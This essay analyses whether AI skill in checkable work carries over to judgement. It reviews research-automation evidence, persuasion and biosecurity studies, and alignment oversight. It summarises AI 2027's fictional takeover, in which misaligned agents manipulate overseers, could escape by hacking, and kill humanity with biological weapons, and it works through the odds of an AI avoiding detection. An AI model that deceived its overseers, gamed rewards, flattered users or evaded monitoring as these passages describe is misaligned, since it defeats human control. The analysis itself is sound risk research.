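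Anthropic's figures also show fast progress where work can be checked. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But human review couldn't keep up, as at the company that tripled its pull requests. Review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising while people decide the direction.

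One Anthropic figure does concern research taste. The company compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The significance of this result depends on which decisions the test included. Decisions that had turned out to be mistakes would be easy to improve on, and a model that did well on them might still do badly on ordinary decisions.

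Outsiders can rarely check any of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6. It cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic gave its staff. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

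### Two papers that their judges rejected

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI agents on the parts of research that have no automatic check. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

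One question was whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the incoming data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

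The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But people had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, and they extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The papers scored 2 out of 6 ("reject") and 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the work that followed was poor. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no such alarm could exist. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished having spent less than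 half of their $3,000.

The agents did have a checker of sorts, an AI reviewer that read each draft and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, such as hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and never went back to redesign the experiments. A failed software test usually points to something specific to repair, but correcting hand-picked data may mean starting again.

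Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer of this kind could lead to quick progress if companies used it in reinforcement learning, provided it can recognise good research. Their experiment can't show whether it can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A reviewer used in training would also be a judging model, with the weaknesses that the rubric experiments exposed.

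The team then gave the question about tabular data to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This agent found and used data that had changed in the real world, whereas the earlier one had relied almost entirely on data with artificial changes. But it used up its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

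Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

It is harder to tell whether AI companies need this kind of research at all. Agents have already beaten human baselines at some narrower tasks, such as finding faster ways to train a small language model. If companies can get most of their progress by improving well-chosen metrics, an agent that would never get a paper into NeurIPS could still speed them up a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development consists of improving such metrics.

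### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if this product is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

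The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate the effect of algorithms at 6.5, which means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

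They have almost no direct evidence on how much capability helps research, so they work out how large that effect would have to be. The effect must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI sped up engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, too little to sustain the loop. METR's survey of technical workers found smaller self-reported gains, of 1.4 to 2 times. The same formula gives:

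| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |

A self-sustaining loop would have needed a more than tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues say that even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only people's work, while research also depends on computing power.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.56, an improvement in algorithms leads to a second one 56% as large as the first, then a third 31% as large as the first, and so on, for a total of 2.3 times the original. At 0.28, the total is 1.4 times the original.

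The recent strength could also be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the strength over those points would be 1.13, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation is a reason to doubt that such an acceleration had begun by September 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

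Speed also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this "generation time" as pivotal but neglected, and argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. Rounds that improve prompts or the code that runs a model can be quick because checking the changes takes hours, but rounds take much longer when only a large training run can test a change.

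Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models less expensive to run, than with designing new architectures. This could produce a "growth spurt" that fades. Code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. If AI improves one part of training while another stays the same, the unimproved part soon accounts for most of the cost, as the human steps do in a partly automated job.

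### Can quantity make up for mediocre taste?

Greenblatt thinks an AI with poor research taste could still be useful if it worked cheaply and tirelessly enough. His understanding is that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with unremarkable taste would speed it up considerably. He thinks moderately better models might resemble such engineers, with people still supplying ideas and some of the judgement. He also imagines an extreme case in which AI does easily checked software work a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but stays the same at everything else. He expects that AI research would then speed up massively, probably through very different methods from today's, such as running enormous numbers of tiny experiments.

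He has seen a modest version of this himself. While trying to automate small AI safety projects, he found that poor judgement was the biggest obstacle, and he often compensated by making the AI do the work much more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. That was enough for straightforward research that would take a person between a day and a few weeks.

The difficulty comes when each attempt is expensive. Greenblatt points out that to get more out of a fixed supply of expensive experiments than top experts do, an AI would effectively need taste at least as good as theirs. He thought that was at least several years away at the current pace. Companies also can't train models on experiments as large as the ones they will later run, so the skill has to carry over from smaller ones. He thinks carrying it over might not be hard.

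Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has enough computing power for 100 full-size experiments a month. One in ten of its best researcher's ideas works, compared with one in fifty of its AI's. Testing 100 of the researcher's ideas would therefore yield about 10 successes. But the AI can first try 1,000 ideas in small experiments that each use 1% as much computing power, leaving enough for 90 full-size ones. If all 20 of the AI's good ideas and 10% of its bad ones pass the small experiments, 118 ideas remain, and testing 90 of them yields about 15 successes.

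| Who has the ideas | Small experiments first? | Successes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Best researcher | No | 10 |
| AI | No | 2 |
| AI | Yes, and they pass 10% of bad ideas | 15 |
| AI | Yes, and they pass 50% of bad ideas | 4 |

The AI beats the researcher as long as the small experiments pass fewer than about one in six of the bad ideas. So quantity can make up for mediocre taste, but only where small experiments predict the results of large ones well. Taste would still be valuable even then, since the researcher would get 47 successes if she could supply 1,000 ideas of her usual quality and have AI run the same small experiments.

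Small experiments seem to be an imperfect guide to how well improvements work at full size. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that algorithms for the initial stage of training improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 for the largest. If that is right, small tests greatly understate the value of some of the best improvements, and a lab that relied on those tests would discard some of these improvements.

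Computing power for experiments is also in heavy demand. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. OpenAI reports that new security rules restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, and that the computing devoted to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models and took up about 85% of the freed capacity in the same week, which suggests that OpenAI had no computing to spare.

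This doesn't prove that a shortage of chips would stop an acceleration. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily extra labour can replace computing power in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. AI could also reduce the computing power that experiments need by writing faster code, which is one of the checkable tasks it does well. When Greenblatt tested AI on a well-optimised research problem, however, it spent most of its time on small adjustments and a good deal of time waiting for runs to finish, though he thinks better prompts would easily fix some of the waste.

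### Would faster research improve judgement?

Even a successful loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help find better algorithms, which are the only ones that feed back into the loop, from the "broad" ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI could therefore become much better at mathematics, code optimisation and other easily checked work while its business advice improved slowly or reached a limit.

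A lack of data is the most likely cause of such a limit. A more efficient algorithm learns more from the same examples, but it doesn't create records of what would have happened to firms that stayed out of Brazil. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an argument that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data. If so, an automated researcher would have to collect or build better data, and Greenblatt isn't sure that this work can be checked.

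The gap could close suddenly if the loop produced a different kind of algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise benchmark scores, might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. A model that could learn as much from twenty market entries as today's models do from thousands of scored attempts would no longer need an automatic check for every skill.

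## Do fast takeover scenarios depend mainly on checkable work?

A lab that automated its research would have better AI systems, but those systems would still have to gain power over people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story of how this could happen. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its successive models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, one in which people slow down and keep control and one in which AI takes over. At publication, the forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved the median later by another year and a half. The abilities that each step needs matter more for the question of verifiability than the dates do.

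### From coder to researcher

By early 2026 in the story, Agent-1 has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. It solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but does badly at long tasks, even simple ones such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company.

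Agent-3 follows in March and can do any coding task in AI research faster and more cheaply than the best human engineer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because extra code helps less and less and other parts of the research slow it down. The company still needs people for their research taste, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think is hard to train because feedback takes longer and there is less data.

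Up to this point the story depends on little besides checkable work. The step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, which takes until August, requires more, including a method called iterated distillation and amplification. The company has a model spend far more effort than usual on a problem, for instance by running many copies and keeping the best answers. It then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, and repeats the process with the new model. The method requires some way to recognise the best answers, so early versions worked on mathematics and coding. By March 2027 in the story, models can judge subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough for the method to improve them at many other tasks.

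That assumption matters a great deal. If 20% of a model's answers are good, and the judge accepts all the good answers and half of the bad ones, only 33% of the accepted answers are good, and the next model learns mostly from bad answers. The rubric experiments suggest that the problem would get worse with further training, because the model learns which bad answers its judge accepts.

OpenBrain also trains research taste directly. A thousand copies of Agent-3 get a few hundred chips and some research challenges, and they score higher for more impressive progress. That reward can be gamed, and in the story Agent-3 sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting, but its research still improves. This could happen, and a lab might also get by with mediocre taste and a huge number of small experiments, but nobody has yet shown that either approach works at this scale.

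### From researcher to ruler

By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing AI research at about 50 times human thinking speed, and each is better at it than any person. Agent-4 has also developed goals that conflict with OpenBrain's. The company's safety team notices warning signs, but the evidence is circumstantial, and China's leading AI company is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, mainly out of fear of losing the race. If two of the six had voted the other way, the takeover would have stalled.

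From November, events in the scenario depend on different skills. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own goals, and Agent-5 uses office politics to make sure that the committee sees evidence that earns it more freedom and nothing alarming. By the end of the year, Agent-5 is advising cabinet members, powerful members of Congress and military leaders, many of whom talk to it for hours a day. OpenBrain hasn't explicitly trained it for any of this. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume the strongest form of transfer from checkable work to judgement, in which Agent-5 can quickly teach itself to surpass top human experts outside AI research from easily available material.

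AI 2027 deliberately avoids assuming that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charm as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already believe that it is trustworthy and that a pause would hand victory to China. If that is right, the political stage of the takeover requires much less than superhuman judgement.

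It does need people to trust the AI. In June, Agent-3 has begun advising OpenBrain on matters such as resource allocation, and the company relies on it more as its short-term decisions turn out well. It is less helpful with decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear. By December, officials are relying on its successor for those decisions too, because they have extended the trust that AI earned on checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

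In the last stage, the AIs expand into physical industry. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries open special economic zones where AI plans the factories and the government waives red tape. Human workers build the factories, following Agent-5's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect such an economy to double in about a year, compared with roughly twenty years for today's. As one reference point, they note that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

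In the AI 2027 scenario, the American and Chinese AIs agree in 2029 on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the AI waits because it can move against humans only after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

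### Escape instead of promotion

*AI 2027* also describes a more direct route to takeover, which its plot doesn't take. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped the company, it might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The team has tested only whether Agent-2 could do this, not whether it would want to. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December, but prefers to wait because people might still be able to switch it off.

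An escaped AI would at first depend mainly on hacking, which is much closer to checkable work than lobbying is, and it wouldn't need a promotion, a friendly committee or anyone's trust. But it would give up most of what makes Agent-5 powerful, including OpenBrain's chips, the job of designing its own successor, and the government's help building factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt how effective Agent-2 would be as the weeks went by. It would have to get money, recruit helpers and plan against governments looking for it, so this route also needs judgement, but later and with fewer people on the AI's side.

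Companies can train models to hack because it is easy to check whether a break-in worked. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the skill to come from the same training environments that teach coding and web browsing. GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench show that current models are very good at one part of hacking, working out what a program does without its source code. Those results don't show that a model could stay unnoticed for months in a network whose defenders are hunting for intruders. How well a practice network can test that depends on how closely it imitates the defenders.

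### Persuasion has a score

Persuasion takes judgement, but its immediate effect is easy to measure, because people can rate their opinions before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare AI with human experts in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

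AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than random members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The researchers estimated that none of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the average AI. Letting the debaters practise against the AI and study its replies narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

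The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and false claims were about as effective as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

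In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable. The human persuaders' effects had vanished.

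The experiments used paid strangers, whereas Agent-5 has to keep the confidence of a few officials over months and years, with a lot at stake and other people arguing against it. But someone who talks to an AI for hours every day gives it constant opportunities to renew a fading effect. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversation as a question for future research.

A company could also train models on this kind of score. The participants earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs roughly £3, and 100,000 of them would cost around £300,000. That is much slower and more expensive than running a test suite, but a small expense for a leading AI company. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, doesn't share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with the change in each participant's opinion could help someone train a persuasive model.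 But such training would reward the immediate change of opinion, most of which fades.

### Choosing the next move

Scoring a long-range strategy by its results means waiting years for them, and the profit of a simulated business measures only success with simulated customers.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested a smaller task, choosing a single next step, using 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents received the records that existed at the time, and a marking scheme of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria compared each answer with the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so their difficulty was in recognising what mattered without being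 told.

Some of the low scores result from the study's design. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed easily, each agent tried each task only once, and the laboratory's own choice wasn't necessarily the best one. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions was more favourable to AI. Still, choosing an experiment is simpler than gaining control of a government, where opponents can hide their plans and try to stop the takeover.

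### Biology on a screen and at the bench

In biology, researchers have tested AI's help both on a computer and in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study of novices who spent up to 13 hours on computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

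The laboratory results were much weaker. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Four of the 77 who could use language models as well as the internet completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

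The models may still have helped. People who had them tended to get further through each procedure. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected completion rates of 27% with the models and 12% without.

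The details don't fit neatly with the idea that AI helps most where work can be checked. The clearest benefit was in keeping cells alive, a hands-on skill that people usually learn from a mentor. With the models, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI did better at all but one of 22 steps. The exception was completing the DNA-cloning task, where the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, although a computer can check much of that planning.

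*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The participants' lack of practical experience therefore wasn't the only obstacle. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so a new trial might turn out differently. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, but it also cites agents that beat the median expert at laboratory automation.

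All of this concerns what a novice could do with AI's help. It is less relevant to the ending of *AI 2027*, where a superintelligent system has had robots, laboratories and government support for two years.

### Factories give slow answers

A factory's output is easy to count, but only after the factory has produced it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a similar delay on a smaller scale. GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein without living cells, robots in Boston tested them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. After more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The robots could test thousands of mixtures side by side, but GPT-5 got only six rounds of feedback in six months, as many as a coding agent with a test suite could get in an hour.

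People also did much of the work. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that they chose the problem and set the limits within which GPT-5 could experiment. The biggest improvement came when GPT-5 got internet access and data-analysis tools, but the team improved the DNA template and the cell extract at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. The project also had an unusually clear target, which was cost in dollars per gram. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes ordinary laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

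A superintelligent designer might need far fewer trials, as Kokotajlo and colleagues assume, but it would then have to rely more on its judgement to predict what will work without testing it.

### One success or a thousand

The abilities differ in how dependable they have to be, as well as in how easily anyone can check them:

| Ability | Is there a cheap check? | What the evidence shows | What *AI 2027* needs |
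|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes for function, no for quality | Very long jobs where tests exist, though maintainers reject much code that passes | Many attempts, with tests to catch mistakes |
| AI research | For most engineering, but not for choosing questions | Agents did the engineering for two papers, which reviewers rejected | A few good ideas among many, and a way to recognise them |
| Hacking | Yes for getting in, no for staying hidden | Very high scores on analysing programs | One success to get in, then reliable concealment |
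| Persuasion | Fairly cheap for immediate effects | Better than experts in short chats, but most of the effect fades | Lasting influence over a few people |
| Long-range strategy | No | The best agents met 41% of the criteria for choosing a next step | Few serious mistakes over several years |
| Biological work | Often on a computer, rarely in a laboratory | Large help to novices on screen, no significant gain in the laboratory with 2025 models | One attack that works the first time |
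| Running industry | Output is easy to measure but slow to arrive | A 40% cost reduction in a robotic laboratory, with much human help | Dependable operation for years |

A common argument for taking the danger seriously despite AI's unreliability is that an attacker needs to succeed only once and can keep trying. This is true as long as the failures go unnoticed. Suppose each attempt to break into a system succeeds 5% of the time, and each failure exposes the attacker with probability d, which ends the campaign. The chance of eventually getting in is

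0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × d)

The attacker's chance of succeeding before being exposed is 84% if one failure in a hundred exposes the attacker, 34% if one in ten does, and 10% if half of them do. China's leaders face this problem in *AI 2027*. They think they can steal an OpenBrain model perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten security, so they have to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

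The longer an AI has to hide its intentions, the more likely it is to be caught. If it takes 1,000 deceptive actions and people have a one in 1,000 chance of noticing each one, it has only a 37% chance of escaping notice. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to reduce the risk to about one in 20,000 per action. The evidence on agents' consistency gives little reason to expect that from anything like today's systems. But being caught once doesn't necessarily stop the AI. OpenBrain's staff catch Agent-4, and the committee keeps using it because the evidence is ambiguous.

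The AI can't retry the final attack, since the survivors of a failed attempt would know what they were facing. It therefore has a reason to wait until its position is overwhelming, as it does in the story.

### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be seen as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, not as an autonomous superintelligence. They separate three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as language models. Companies turn these into products, such as code editors. People and organisations then adopt the products and adapt to them, which is the slowest process. In safety-critical and other consequential uses, they expect adoption to lag decades behind technical ability, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit its speed. They think benchmarks measure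 progress in methods but are a poor guide to economic impact. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products.

This argument is weakest against the automation of coding and research, because an AI company can start using its own new model the day it finishes training. It is much stronger where Agent-5 needs other people's permission. A general can't use a test suite to decide whether AI should control weapons, so he will want to see how the system behaves in the field and to know who answers for its mistakes, and both normally take years. In the story, the armed forces are deploying Agent-5 widely within about eight months of its creation.

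In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues account for institutional delay. The Defense Department is slow to adopt OpenBrain's models in late 2026 because of bureaucracy and procurement rules, and in 2028 new medicines still move through the US regulator very slowly, though faster than ever before. They expect fear of China and consistently good advice from the AI to remove the most important delays. Governments have sometimes moved that fast in wartime. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the conversion of car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War, though governments then already knew what planes and tanks were good for.

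The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. This reasoning is sound, because a slow start is compatible with a sudden change later, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect such a change.

A stronger reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about delays in the economy rather than in AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automating the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If AI can improve a long way through software alone, most of that improvement could happen before hospitals, ministries and armies have adopted much AI. The systems they later considered trusting would then be far more capable than any that exist today. Checkable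 work could therefore lead to power in areas where work can't be checked, though this depends on whether AI research can speed itself up without good research taste.

Strategic skill might also come from imitation. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about history, politics and military planning, which could supply much of the skill needed if a typical lobbyist's ability is enough. Training on checkable work may also help, as it improved conversation in the small models that practised only mathematics. But making a plan that holds up for two years against suspicious people with conflicting interests is much harder than writing a better chat reply, and nobody has shown that practising mathematics or coding teaches a model to do it.

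Coding automation is therefore the only stage of *AI 2027* that rests mainly on checkable work, and it is also the closest to what exists now. Automating research depends on checkable engineering, plus either a new ability to judge ideas or small experiments that can test them instead. Gaining political power depends on short-term persuasion, which AI can already do, and on strategy and concealment, which it would have to learn through an unproven transfer of skill from checkable work. Gaining physical power requires the same transfer, because measurements from factories and laboratories arrive too slowly for trial and error at the story's pace. Someone who doubts that skill in checkable work carries over to judgement can accept the story up to March 2027, but has reason to doubt it once Agent-3 learns from work that has no answer key.

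## Does slow progress on judgement make a takeover less likely, or oversight weaker?

If skill in checkable work doesn't carry over to judgement, Agent-5 can't do what the scenario in *AI 2027* requires. It would be a superb programmer that misjudged generals and missed obvious risks, and people would have more time to prepare for a more dangerous AI.

But preparing takes judgement too. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, includes many questions whose answers no machine can check. If AI speeds up work on capability more than work on safety, human oversight will fall behind.

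Both arguments can be right at once. Suppose that without AI's help, a dangerous system and the methods for controlling it are each ten years of research away. Suppose also that AI can make research ten times faster, and that 80% of capability research is checkable but only 40% of safety research is. (All these figures are invented.)

| What AI speeds up | Dangerous system arrives after | Control methods arrive after |
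|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 10 years |
| Checkable research only | 2.8 years | 6.4 years |
| All research | 1 year | 1 year |

AI's poor judgement delays the dangerous system by almost two years compared with the last row. It also leaves 3.6 years in which the system exists without the methods for controlling it.

### Which parts of alignment research can people check?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge it:

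| Kind of research | How people judge it | Capability example | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A measured score improves | Predicting text more accurately | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions, mathematics | Interpreting why a training method helped | Showing that practice at writing insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
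| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | An overall plan for building general AI | Identifying threats that no existing system poses |

The argument that oversight will fall behind can be put together from his essay in six steps:

1. Developers can automate work more easily when they can tell good results from bad, because they can train on the verdicts and fix what goes wrong.
2. Capability research has an unusually large number of scores to improve.
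3. Some alignment research is conceptual, so no experiment can settle it before people have to rely on it.
4. People judge conceptual work poorly. Disagreements in philosophy and politics last far longer than those in biology.
5. Building a safe superintelligence requires a good deal of conceptual work.
6. Mistakes cost more in alignment. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed argument that a system is safe.

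The fifth step is the least secure. Carlsmith assumes it, though he finds some common arguments for it inconclusive. He also thinks people may need few conceptual advances to build an AI that matches the best human experts at alignment research, and that this AI could then help with the rest.

The second step is true, but it leaves out some advantages of alignment research. Its experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments, and researchers can inspect a model's internals far more easily than a neuroscientist can inspect a brain. Poor judgement also slows capability research, since a company that follows an AI's flattering but mistaken plan wastes months. Businesses want AI to design products and cure diseases, so they will pay for better ways to judge such work. Carlsmith warns that these improvements could come too late if companies automate AI research first and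 biology afterwards.

He expects that an AI able to take control from people would also be able to do alignment research as well as the best experts, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If so, the skill that makes AI dangerous could also make it useful for safety. People would still have to get the AI to do the research honestly, and be able to recognise good work when it did.

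### Judging work that nobody can reproduce

People can judge a piece of research by examining it or by examining where it came from. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still check whether its authors are respected and whether other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob couldn't have invented so much detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be very weak evidence, because he could have invented the detail.

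One way to examine a model is to test how well its skill carries over from easy problems to hard ones. Suppose physicists can check answers to problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model only on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results are some evidence that a model trained on both levels could be trusted on level 3.

Researchers can also test whether AI helps people judge work beyond their own expertise. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent string theory results from a model's training data, then asking physicists from other fields to reach those results with the model's help. In philosophy, where the right answers aren't known, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and see whether AI helps readers find them. These are ordinary experiments, so AI could run large numbers of them. Carlsmith is optimistic mainly because automating the checkable part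 of alignment research in this way could improve people's ability to judge the rest.

He doesn't claim that these methods will always be enough. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't assess new work in string theory, even if AIs split it into small questions and debated each one. Experts might be equally unable to assess research far beyond their own.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic difficulty that the step from level 2 to level 3 is always an extrapolation, because measuring it would require the ability to mark level 3. The paper also disputes Amodei's hope that training on a wide range of mostly checkable tasks will produce good judgement. The fact that models write well is weak evidence about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because people can judge writing reliably enough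 to train models on it directly. On tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

### Automated researchers against ten known failures

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised the question of whether models that help develop their successors could help alignment researchers in the same way. An August study is the strongest evidence that they can, at least for some of the work.

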